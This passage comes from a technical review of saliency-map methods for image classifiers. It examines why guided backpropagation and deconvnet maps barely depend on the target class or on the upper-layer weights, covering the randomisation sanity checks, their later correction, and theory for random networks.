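In *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016) also trained decoders, but gave them the activations as well as the switches. A decoder with the true switches recovered the shapes in the picture from the fifth pooling layer of VGG-16, while one that put values at fixed positions produced a blur. Reconstructions from every layer of AlexNet looked almost perfect with the true switches, including those from the last layer, which holds the 1,000 class scores. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the activations preserve nearly everything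 about the picture except some details of location. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues object that the switches alone are enough for a good reconstruction, so the experiment cannot show that the activations preserved the picture.

That objection seems right, and it also matters for saliency maps. Without switches, Dosovitskiy and Brox could reconstruct only a blurred version of the picture from AlexNet's last layer, with the right colours and rough positions. Even this reconstruction depended mostly on the small scores of the many unlikely classes, and the five largest scores contributed little. A single target logit is therefore hardly enough to determine what the picture looks like.

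Dosovitskiy and Brox also found evidence that on/off patterns can be informative. When they gave every active unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer the same value, the reconstruction hardly changed. This did not hold for networks trained only to reconstruct pictures, so it is a property of this trained classifier, not of ReLUs in general.

### Why switches rank higher for error than for sharpness

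In the trilobite comparison, masks improved sharpness more than switches did, but switches reduced the reconstruction error more. One reason is that squared error depends heavily on exact positions. Suppose a picture contains a thin line of value 1 on a background of 0, and the decoder's input only narrows the line's position to two neighbouring columns. A sharp line gives a squared error of 0 per row in the right column and 2 in the wrong one, so choosing a column at random gives 1 on average. A blurred line, with 0.5 in both columns, looks worse but always gives an error of 0.5 per row.

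Dosovitskiy and Brox observed that an earlier inversion method by Mahendran and Vedaldi gave sharper reconstructions of real pictures than their own, but with much higher errors, because it got the colours and the exact placement of small details wrong. Switches record the positions within each window that a decoder needs to avoid such errors.

The other reason is that a trained decoder can learn new weights for the records it receives, while the backward pass uses the classifier's own filters and a fixed rule. A decoder could learn, for example, which switch positions usually go with a dark-to-light edge. The inverse networks therefore test how much information the records contain, and the eight-way comparison tests how well a fixed rule turns that information into a clear picture.

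The switches also reveal part of the masks, because if any unit in a pooling window is active, the unit with the maximum is active too. This may be why adding masks to switches reduced the error by only 15%.

### The comparison with Fourier phase

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the bottleneck information to phase in the Fourier transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. Replacing all the amplitudes with random ones but keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original picture visible.

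The backward pass is similar. The switches record where filters responded, much as phase determines where a wave's peaks are, and the strength of the backward signal corresponds to amplitude. Flipping a wave's sign shifts its phase by half a cycle, and backward rectification prevents the corresponding change of sign. When Mahendran and Vedaldi started guided backpropagation and the deconvnet from random positive signals, the results resembled a picture with its original phases and random amplitudes.

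The analogy is loose, and they call the two only "somewhat similar". Phases and amplitudes together restore a picture exactly, but e and r generally do not. Equating r alone with phase is also misleading, because the plain gradient has the same masks and switches as guided backpropagation but produces no clear edges. The polarity comes from the rectification rule, which forces every signal to be positive.

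The analogy can also cover the plain gradient. Fourier amplitudes are never negative, and multiplying them by random signs would shift about half of the waves by half a cycle, which would largely destroy the edges. The mixed signs in the plain gradient could have a similar effect. But the analogy doesn't predict how much a map should change from one class to another.

### How a map can find the object but not the class

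According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, the bottleneck information also explains why a map highlights the foreground object whichever logit one selects. The forward pass has already detected the object, and the masks determine which units can pass a signal back, whatever the target.

Suppose 30% of the units in a deep layer are active over the object, but only 5% over the background. A signal from any logit then has six times as many open paths over the object. If all the signals are positive and about equally strong, as rectification tends to make them, their sum is also about six times as large there. If their signs are random, as they might be in the plain gradient, the sum is typically only about 2.4 times as large (the square root of six). Both maps would be stronger over the object, but the contrast would be greater in the guided map.

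The deconvnet does not use the ReLU masks, so units over the background can pass on positive signals as easily as units over the object. This is consistent with its nearly uniform response when the backward pass starts from the logits. In a later segmentation test, the deconvnet did no better than a fixed blob. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that selecting the foreground requires both the masks and the switches.

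Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the same idea to LRP. In each of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, they found that the LRP maps for a picture's three most likely classes were almost identical, and that a map for ten classes chosen at random from the top 100 was almost identical to them too. In a picture with a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each showed both animals. They argue that only active units and the maxima in pooling windows can receive a signal, so the same pixels receive one for every class. They believe this also explains the results for deconvnets, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

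This argument is incomplete because the same set of pixels can receive very different values. The plain gradient passes through the same masks and switches as guided backpropagation, yet its pixel values change strongly with the class. Gu and colleagues also separated the zebra from the elephant by subtracting a second LRP map, made for the opposite of the target class. The class must therefore have affected the values in the LRP maps, although a larger shared part hid the difference. The masks and switches limit where a signal can go, but in guided backpropagation it is backward rectification that makes the values alike. The form of LRP that Gu and colleagues tested has a comparable restriction, since above the first layer it uses only positive weights.

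## Experiments that randomise the network's weights

Swapping the target changes only the signal at the top of the network. Another test changes the network itself by replacing the weights of its last layers with random ones. The lower layers of a classifier detect features such as edges and fur, and the last layers combine these features into one logit per class. After randomisation, the logit labelled "junco" (a small bird) no longer has anything to do with juncos, so a map that explained the trained network's junco logit should change. If the map stays the same, it cannot be showing how the trained network weighted the features for and against that class.

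Randomising only the last layer is close to swapping the target class, because the masks and switches below stay the same and only the signal passed back into those layers changes. One difference is that the new logit's weights are unrelated to the old ones, whereas the logits of two similar classes may share features. Randomising more layers also changes the masks and switches from the lowest randomised layer upward, which swapping the target never does. Once the first layer is random too, all the masks and switches come from an untrained network.

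### Cascading and layer-by-layer randomisation

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting test as highly recognised among researchers who study explanations of AI.

The largest network in the experiment was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier built from blocks of convolutional layers. In cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layer's weights, then those of the block below it as well, and so on until no trained weights remained. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they randomised one block at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

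The researchers compared each map made after randomising the weights with the original, using SSIM and Spearman's rank correlation. They computed the rank correlation both with and without the signs of the pixel values. They also correlated the two maps' histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map. The plain gradient map changed when the weights did. According to the published results, the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps did not. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a coarse class activation map.

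The results for integrated gradients depend on how the maps are compared. This method averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the picture and multiplies the average by the pixel values. Its maps still showed the outline of a junco after several blocks had random weights, and SSIM and the unsigned rank correlation reflected this. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Multiplying by the pixel values keeps the bird visible whatever the gradient is, so only the signs reveal the change. Signs are unlikely to reveal changes in guided backpropagation maps in the same way, because backward rectification stops the signals from changing sign.

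### The correction to the guided backpropagation result

In the 2018 conference version, Adebayo and colleagues wrote that guided backpropagation maps "show no change regardless of model degradation". This was wrong, and Sixt and colleagues confirm in a footnote that the code had a bug.

Adebayo and colleagues have since updated the paper and published an erratum with their code. According to the erratum, the guided backpropagation map does not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers distorts it. They also say that the map from a completely random network still looks very similar to the input, and that the paper's overall findings are unchanged.

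The 2018 claim was that the fully random network's map matches the trained network's map, but the claim that remains in the erratum compares the random network's map with the picture. Both maps could resemble the picture and still differ from each other, as Nie and colleagues had already seen in VGG-16. With random weights, the guided map reproduced every fine detail of the picture, while the trained network's map left out some of the background.

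The corrected claim is enough to explain why the maps barely depend on the target class, because the higher layers turn features into class scores. It does not support the broader conclusion that guided backpropagation maps do not depend on the model. A guided map might still help someone check whether a network's early filters have trained properly.

Later descriptions often miss this distinction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the guided map as similar throughout the cascade, "even after a global change of the model". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) more softly calls the map "visually largely independent of the model's parameters", but it also reports the result without distinguishing higher from lower layers. It correctly credits Adebayo and colleagues with a result about guided backpropagation only, although the section also covers deconvnets.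 The 2018 experiment did not include the deconvnet, so evidence about that method must come from elsewhere.

### VGG-16 with partly trained weights

The erratum does not specify where the higher layers end. Nie and colleagues give a rough answer for guided backpropagation on VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers in five groups, followed by three fully connected layers. They loaded the trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers' weights random.

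The guided map lost more and more of the background as the trained part of the network grew from the first convolutional layer to the first layer of the fifth group. Extending the trained part further hardly changed the map, which looked almost the same whether the dense layers had trained or random weights. The dense layers compute the class scores from the convolutional features and hold about 124 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights, so most of the network's weights have little influence on the map.

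Nie and colleagues also did the reverse, loading the trained weights everywhere except in one layer.

| Layer with random weights | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurry |
| First layer of the third group | Clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth group | Clean, without the background |

Nie and colleagues conclude that earlier convolutional layers matter more for the map than later ones. However, the experiment cannot fully separate the layers' effects. If the first layer is random, every trained layer above it receives input unlike its training input, so its forward mask changes too. Some of the blur may come from those masks rather than the first layer's filters. Nie and colleagues also judged these maps by eye and used only guided backpropagation.

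Even so, the two sets of maps contradict the claim of complete invariance and agree well with the erratum. The trained convolutional weights determine which parts of the image remain in the guided backpropagation map, and the dense weights have almost no effect on it.

### The same test on other modified methods

Sixt and colleagues point out that Adebayo and colleagues had reported a failure only for guided backpropagation. They ran cascading randomisation on VGG-16 with many more methods and plotted SSIM against the number of randomised layers, with 99% bootstrap confidence intervals. These intervals are computed by recalculating an average on many random resamples of the data, so they show how much a curve depends on which images were sampled.

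The maps from the deconvnet, guided backpropagation, RectGrad and most other modified backpropagation methods did not depend on the weights of the later layers. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference picture, was an exception. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a similar division, in which DeepLIFT and all methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to randomisation.

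Given the confidence intervals, the high similarity is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it may come from outlines of the picture that survive randomisation. But if those outlines make up most of both maps, that is a problem for a method meant to explain a class.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also included the deconvnet. They treated randomised weights as a software bug, such as code that accidentally resets part of a trained network. They reached the corrected conclusion that modified backpropagation methods that aggregate positive signals are invariant to the weights of the higher layers, and are therefore ineffective for finding such a bug.

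### Random labels

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures instead of randomising the weights. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient maps changed substantially. The guided maps changed too, but still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone who saw only these maps could take them for sensible explanations.

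This is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than the randomisation of the top layers. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on an empty background, so a network that has memorised "this particular 0 has the label 7" also has to use the strokes of the 0. A map that highlights the strokes may therefore be correct for both networks.

A smaller change to the labels does not distinguish the methods either. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10% of the labels flipped. For training pictures with wrong labels, they compared this network's maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods they tested, including the plain gradient.

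### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks places where brightness changes sharply. It needs no training and no network, so its output cannot explain a classification. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps from Inception v3 and found that the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. Since an edge detector also outlines a bird in an image, a similar crisp outline in a saliency map does not show that the network used the bird to classify the image.

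To explain the resemblance, they analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter w, a ReLU and an output that adds up all the activations. Away from the border of the picture, the derivative with respect to pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_m a_(i+k, j+m) w_km

where k and m run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. The derivative therefore depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. In a uniform area, the same units are active everywhere and the derivative is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the derivative changes as well.

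The effect appears in a single row of pixels, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, with a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Only the unit at the step has a positive input. The derivative is −1 at the pixel just before the step, 1 at the pixel just after it, and 0 everywhere else.

This explains how a forward mask can produce edges, but not why guided backpropagation shows them more clearly than the plain gradient. In this network, the output sums all activations with a weight of 1, so every backward signal that reaches a ReLU is positive. Backward rectification therefore removes nothing, and the two methods give identical maps.

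The guided backpropagation maps that Nie and colleagues made with a trained VGG-16 leave out much of the background, and this filtering depends on the convolutional weights. An edge detector marks the edges of the background as readily as those of the object, so *Trustworthy Machine Learning* overstates the similarity when it describes guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector.

### Tasks with a different correct map

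In many pictures, a trained and a random network might both respond mainly to the one object present, and similar maps would then be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the randomisation test. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures one tests it on. They therefore propose to measure the effect of training on the map for picture x across several tasks t:

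Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, M_t is the network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of the task given the picture. If trained and random networks give different maps on even one suitable task, Λ is usually nonzero.

Some experiments were designed so that the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, the network had to recognise which MNIST pictures were missing half of the digit. In another, each digit appeared with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to identify which shape, if any, had been added, both with 99% accuracy. On the same kind of picture, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

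Yona and Greenfeld's most realistic task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon. One picture came from a group of five classes that determined the label, and the other came from five classes that the network should ignore. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, both methods highlighted only the espresso after fine-tuning, whereas the maps from a random network and the original pretrained network covered both pictures. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

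These results are strong evidence against the claim that guided maps are independent of the model. They are compatible with the corrected claim, because Yona and Greenfeld compared fully trained networks with fully random ones and did not test randomising the top layers alone. In the paired pictures, the baboon never determines the label, so the convolutional layers can learn to suppress it. A guided map would then omit the baboon whichever logit was selected.

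One could check this by randomising the fine-tuned network's last layer. If the guided map still showed only the espresso, it would reflect which features the network had kept, but not how the network chose between "espresso" and "banana". The published evidence is also limited to example maps, with no measure of similarity over many pictures.

### Noise and features that survive randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient when they randomised the weights from the top layer down, but substantially better when they replaced patches of the picture with blurred copies and compared the resulting changes in the softmax score with the map.

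They give several reasons for the conflict. One is that SSIM rewards noise. For each patch of two maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. If they have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.5. As in the target-swapping experiments, noise therefore makes the plain gradient's good result less impressive, but it cannot explain why guided maps stay similar.

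Binder and colleagues also argue that the maps from before and after randomisation should partly agree. They split the network into an untouched lower part φ and a randomised upper part g, so that the output is g(φ(x)). If φ does not respond to a pixel, g cannot respond to it either, whatever its weights. After they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, smooth areas such as the surface of a lake remained unimportant in the LRP maps, and the outline of a fish remained visible.

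The strength of the activations matters too. Suppose one channel has an activation of 10 and another has an activation of 1, and both get new output weights from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The stronger channel then has about a 94% chance of making the larger contribution to the new logit, in absolute size, so a faithful map should often still emphasise it. But its new weight is negative half the time, and the channel should then count against the class. Guided backpropagation cannot show this because it discards negative signals. Its masks also do not record how strong the activations are.

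Randomising a layer in a network with skip connections may change the output less than expected. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained correlated with their earlier values because the skip connections carried the signal past the random layer. A faithful map should then also stay similar. VGG-16 and Inception v3 have no skip connections, so this objection does not affect the main guided backpropagation results.

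These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But the maps still lack class information, because anything a map gets from φ is the same for every class. The blurring test does not show otherwise, because a method can do well on a picture with one main object just by finding that object.

### Removing weights instead of randomising them

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) describes an experiment that removed most of the weights instead of randomising them. This changed the maps.

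The six-filter network from the first section suggests why the two interventions could have different effects. Randomising its output weights leaves all four active filters in place, and any positive combination of them still points roughly towards the picture. Removing every hidden unit except the third instead changes the guided map for class A from (3, 1) to (0, 1) and lowers its cosine with the picture from 0.99 to 0.45.

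Guided maps can therefore depend on how many filters remain without depending much on the values of the top weights. Removing most of a network's weights also changes much more than how it chooses between classes, so a change in the map afterwards is not evidence of class sensitivity.

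## Theory for random networks: why guided backpropagation returns the image

Even when a network's weights are random, its guided backpropagation map still looks like the input image. Nie and colleagues explain why with a proof about a very small random network. The problem is tractable because they can average over random weights without knowing anything about training. They also show what the forward mask and backward rectification each contribute.

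### A random network with one hidden layer

The network has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. (Nie and colleagues count the input too and call it a three-layer network.) The convolutional layer reads the picture as overlapping patches y_1 to y_J, each a list of p numbers. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels on a colour picture, p is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The layer applies the same N filters, w_1 to w_N, to every patch, so the logit of class k is

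S_k = Σ_j Σ_i V_ijk · max(w_i · y_j, 0)

where V_ijk is the weight from filter i at patch j to that logit. Every entry of the filters and of V is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

As in the six-filter network, the signal that arrives at each ReLU is just the weight to the target logit, here V_ijk. Patch j therefore contributes the following to the map:

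M_jk = Σ_i h(V_ijk) · m_ij · w_i

Here h is backward rectification, which the plain gradient omits, and m_ij is the forward mask, which is 1 or 0 (always 1 for the deconvnet). The full map sums these contributions, each placed at the position of its patch.

### Why the patch comes back

Random filters point in all directions equally often, so about half of them have a positive product with a given patch, and the mask keeps those. Each filter also has a mirror image on the other side of the line along which the patch points. The mirror image is just as likely to occur and has the same product with the patch, so on average the sideways parts of the two cancel. The part along the patch is positive for every filter the mask keeps, so it does not cancel. The average masked filter is

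E[m · w] = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, meaning the square root of its summed squared values.

The weights V are positive and negative equally often and average zero. Rectification removes the negative ones, which leaves an average of c / √(2π), or about 0.4c. Since V is independent of the filters, the two averages multiply:

E[M_jk] = N · (c² / 2π) · y_j / ‖y_j‖

With enough filters, the sum is close to this average, so it points along the patch. The class k does not appear on the right-hand side, because the weights of every class have the same distribution.

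Guided backpropagation needs both the mask and positive weights to recover the image. The plain gradient uses the mask, but its weights average to zero, so its average map is zero. The deconvnet has no mask, so its filters point in all directions and cancel even though its weights are positive.

In a similar problem, called one-bit compressed sensing, a signal must be recovered from only the signs of random measurements. The forward mask records such signs, since it shows whether each filter's response to a patch is positive. *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* (Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues, 2012) notes that the signs lose the signal's magnitude, so at best its direction can be recovered. Likewise, a guided backpropagation map can at best recover the direction of each patch.

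### The image or a locally normalised copy

Nie and colleagues state their theorem as "the map is approximately the image", but their proof passes through a more precise result. Before the last simplification, the map is proportional to

Σ_j y_j / ‖y_j‖

with each term placed where its patch was. Every patch is divided by its own length. To get from here to the image, they assume that all patches have the same length and ignore the borders, where fewer patches overlap.

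Patches in real photographs differ a lot in length. Patches with values (3, 4) and (30, 40) both come back as (0.6, 0.8), so a faint texture in a dark corner appears as strongly in the output as the same texture in bright light. The output is therefore a locally normalised copy of the image. The normalisation depends only on the image, so the conclusion about the target class still holds.

Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in the proof of this theorem. The averages given above are correct and easy to check without the proof. Sixt and colleagues later described their own results as in line with this analysis of guided backpropagation.

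A second theorem shows that the deconvnet's map, like the plain gradient's, approaches Gaussian noise as the number of filters grows. According to the proof, the plain gradient's noise still contains a little information about the image, "buried" in its covariance. This seems to be a slip, because the proof projects a filter that the mask switches off onto the plane perpendicular to the patch, but the mask actually sets that filter to zero. With zero in its place, the noise is equally strong in all directions and the image term disappears. The proof also gives the mean square of a rectified weight as c², but it is c²/2. Neither slip affects the theorem, because the maps are rescaled, but both would affect a comparison of maps for two classes.

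Nie and colleagues tested the two theorems on a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, applied at every second pixel of a picture of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable map, while the plain gradient and the deconvnet produced noise.

### How similar the maps for two classes should be

The first theorem covers only the limit of very many filters, but its assumptions are enough to estimate how similar the maps for two classes are in a layer of realistic size. The calculation below is not a published result. It covers a single patch and sets c to 1.

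Classes A and B share the filters and masks but have independent weights V. The cosine between their maps is approximately the average inner product of the two maps divided by the average squared length of one map.

| Rule | Average inner product | Average squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | Np/2 |
| Deconvnet | Np/(2π) | Np/2 |
| Guided backpropagation | Np/(4π) + N(N − 1)/(4π²) | Np/4 + N(N − 1)/(4π²) |

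In the last row, the terms with p come from multiplying each filter by itself, and the terms with N(N − 1) come from pairs of different filters. Different filters contribute because, after masking, they all lean towards the same patch. Dividing the columns, and writing N for N − 1, gives these cosines:

- Plain gradient: 0
- Deconvnet without pooling: 1/π, or about 0.32
- Guided backpropagation: (N/π² + p/π) / (N/π² + p)

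The same averages give the cosine between a guided map and the patch itself, which is 1/√(1 + π²p/N).

| Filter entries p | Filters N | Guided maps for two classes | Guided map and patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 64 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 27 | 256 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 2,700 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 147 | 256 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

A published formula confirms the deconvnet's value. Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2017), in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs*, study how a wide random ReLU layer changes the angle θ between two inputs. The cosine of the new angle is

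(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

In the deconvnet, the inputs to the ReLU are the weights of two unrelated classes, which are at right angles, so θ = 90° and the formula gives 1/π.

The deconvnet's 0.32 comes from the sum of all the filters, a random pattern unrelated to the picture. Both maps contain some amount of this sum because the rectified weights are all positive. Guided backpropagation starts from the same 0.32 when there are few filters and approaches 1 as the number of filters grows relative to their size. In this small network, its maps therefore become less sensitive to the class as the recovered patch improves.

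### Filter size and the number of filters

Nie and colleagues estimate that the number of filters needed for a given error ε grows like p/ε². For 3 by 3 pixel filters on a colour picture, p is 27, so an error of 0.1 requires on the order of a thousand filters (27/0.01 is 2,700). A fully connected layer has no patches, so p is the size of the whole picture, or 150,528 numbers for a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture. By the same estimate, the layer would need millions of hidden units. They conclude that small filters are a second cause of the clear pictures, alongside backward rectification.

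Their experiments are consistent with the theory. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods, including guided backpropagation, produced noise. They then shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels to make larger networks feasible, and increased the hidden layer to 70,000 units. The guided backpropagation map improved, but it was still worse than the map from a convolutional network with only 64 filters.

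That comparison overstates how wasteful the fully connected network is, because it counts filters in one network and units in the other. A convolutional filter has one unit at every position. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels with a step of 2 have 109 × 109 × 64 units, or about 760,000.

The number of units matters because patches overlap. About 12 patches cover each pixel in this network, and their contributions to the pixel all contain the same part of the picture, but mostly independent noise. The picture adds up 12-fold, while the noise grows only by about the square root of 12. Extending the calculation above to overlapping patches of similar length, the cosine between the guided map and the locally normalised picture becomes roughly

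1 / √(1 + π²d/H)

where d is the count of numbers in the picture and H is the total number of hidden units. This gives 0.05 for the fully connected network with 4,096 units, which is indeed noise. It gives about 0.6 both for the one with 70,000 units and for the convolutional network with 64 filters. The convolutional map may have looked better partly because it had 12 times as many pixels, and a viewer's eye averages out some of the noise.

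By this estimate, making the filters smaller does not in itself help, because two effects cancel. A filter twice as wide has four times as many entries, but with the same step, four times as many patches overlap at each pixel. A convolutional layer helps because it gets many units from few weights. The 64 filters have 9,408 weights, while the fully connected layer with 70,000 units has 860 million. Overlap also makes maps for different classes more alike than they are in the single-patch table. For 256 filters of 3 by 3 pixels with a step of 1, the cosine between two guided maps rises from 0.65 to about 0.93.

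Recent measurements on real networks also suggest that how much of a layer's input can be recovered depends on the number of filters relative to the number of directions in which the input patches vary. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, fitted linear decoders to reconstruct a convolutional layer's input patches from its output, in nine networks trained on ImageNet. They counted how many directions account for 98% of the patches' variance and divided this by the number of filters. The higher this ratio, the less of a patch they could recover. In ResNet-50, they compared four layers with the same patch size and the same number of filters. They recovered 85% of the variance in the layer with the lowest ratio (3.5), but only 38% to 52% in the other three, whose ratios were about 7.

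This is only indirect evidence about guided backpropagation. A fitted decoder uses how strongly each unit responded and can ignore directions in which patches never vary, whereas the guided map has noise in all p directions. Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced each layer's filters with random ones and, averaged over layers, recovered more from the random filters in 10 of 13 networks. Random filters therefore do not make a layer worse at preserving its input.

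### What max-pooling does for the deconvnet

The deconvnet does not apply the forward ReLU mask, but its pooling switches carry some of the same information. Each switch selects an active unit whenever its window contains one, so the backward signal passes mostly through filters that have a positive dot product with the image patch, and these filters no longer cancel out when averaged.

Nie and colleagues simplify this by assuming that pooling selects a unit if and only if the unit is active, which makes the deconvnet's formula the same as that of guided backpropagation. The assumption is only roughly true. Suppose each of the four units in a 2 by 2 window is active half of the time, independently of the others. The selected unit is then active in 15 of 16 windows, so the "only if" part nearly holds. But on average two units are active and pooling selects just one, so the "if" part fails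 for about half of the active units. This does little harm because the selected unit is the one that matches its patch best.

In the remaining windows, all four units are off and output zero, but the software still has to send the signal somewhere. The deconvnet then adds a filter that points away from the patch, which guided backpropagation would block with the mask. Such windows are probably more common than 1 in 16, because neighbouring patches overlap and their units tend to be off together. Nie and colleagues point out that using more filters does not remove this error, so the deconvnet can never recover the picture perfectly. They suggest that this may explain the odd texture in its maps.

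When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to the random convolutional network, the deconvnet's output changed from noise to a recognisable cat. The other two methods behaved as before. In a random VGG-16, which also has pooling, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both reproduced the picture, while the plain gradient still gave noise. A random ResNet-50 gave similar results, but with added grid-like textures. They suspect that the skip connections cause these textures, but did not test this.

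### What changes with depth

In a deeper network, the signal that reaches the first convolutional layer is the result of the whole backward pass above it, rather than a single random weight. Nie and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because the signals should still have the only properties that the one-layer proof assumed about V. Each signal is a sum over many units in the next layer, and each term contains a random weight with mean zero, so the sum should be approximately normal with mean zero, and signals at different units should be uncorrelated.

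The argument requires the weights to be independent of the forward masks. Nie and colleagues justify this by saying that one weight among thousands hardly affects whether a unit is active. But their first theorem depends on this same kind of small effect. Each filter entry there has only a slight influence on the mask, and these influences add up over many filters to return the patch. They should add up the same way in a deeper network, making the backward signal at a hidden layer resemble that layer's activations.

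*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* makes this objection and uses it to argue that depth helps. If the upper layers return a signal that resembles the activations, the next layer down weights each filter by how well it matched its patch, which is better than weighting it at random. The paper proves that such a signal brings the map closer to the input if the filters in a layer have equal norms and are orthogonal to each other. A layer cannot meet this condition exactly if it has more filters than each filter has entries, as in the first layer of VGG-16, which has 64 filters with 27 entries each.

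The conclusion does not seem to need the condition, however. With random Gaussian filters, weighting each active filter by its activation gives an average of

E[m · (w · y) · w] = (c²/2) · y

which is the patch itself, with its original length. The local normalisation disappears. The noise is lower as well. For 256 filters with 27 entries, the cosine between the map of one patch and the patch rises from 0.70 to about 0.90. Real backward signals only partly resemble the activations, so they should fall somewhere between these two cases.

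*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* also tested the idea on a VGG-16 with random weights. The experiment replaced the plain gradient's rule with a modified one in more and more layers, starting from the top, and measured the cosine similarity between the map and the input image. The similarity rose as more layers used the modified rule and was highest when the true activations replaced the backward signal.

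Depth also makes the backward signals for different classes more similar. Nie and colleagues do not consider this effect because they look at the signal for one class at a time. In a random network without pooling, the deconvnet's backward pass is a random ReLU network that runs from the logits to the pixels. Tsuchida and colleagues prove that the angle between any two inputs to such a network shrinks towards zero as layers are added. Applying their formula repeatedly to two unrelated classes gives the following cosines.

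| Rectifications | Cosine between the signals for two classes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.92 |

VGG-16 has 15 ReLU layers. The formula assumes very wide, fully connected layers, so these values are only a rough guide to a convolutional network. Jakub and Nica (2023) show in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* that in layers of limited width the angle shrinks exponentially with depth, which is faster than the infinite-width formula implies (in proportion to one over the number of layers).

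A deep random deconvnet without pooling should therefore return nearly the same noise for every class, without recovering any of the image. Image recovery explains what guided backpropagation maps look like, but repeated rectification alone can make maps insensitive to the class.

### Weights that are not Gaussian

The mirror-image argument requires only that filters point in all directions equally often, whatever their lengths. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* therefore generalises the theorem from Gaussian weights to any isotropic (uniformly random in direction) weights with mean zero. It also extends the result from guided backpropagation to RectGrad and a form of LRP, because these methods also filter out negative contributions during the backward pass.

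To test the role of direction, the paper compares three kinds of random weights in VGG-16 on ImageNet validation pictures. The first are Gaussian, and the second come from a uniform distribution on a ring, which is isotropic but not Gaussian. In the third, each weight is drawn separately and uniformly from −1 to 1. This distribution is not isotropic, because filters point towards the corners of a cube more often than towards its faces. The maps resembled the picture in all three cases. Ring weights reproduced it about as well as Gaussian ones, but weights drawn from −1 to 1 did significantly worse with every method and distorted the colours.

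The result for the ring supports the generalisation. The theorem by Nie and colleagues shows only that Gaussian weights are sufficient for recovery, not that other weights fail, so it doesn't predict that Gaussian weights do better than both alternatives. The paper assumes that their theory does predict this, and so also counts the experiment as evidence against it.

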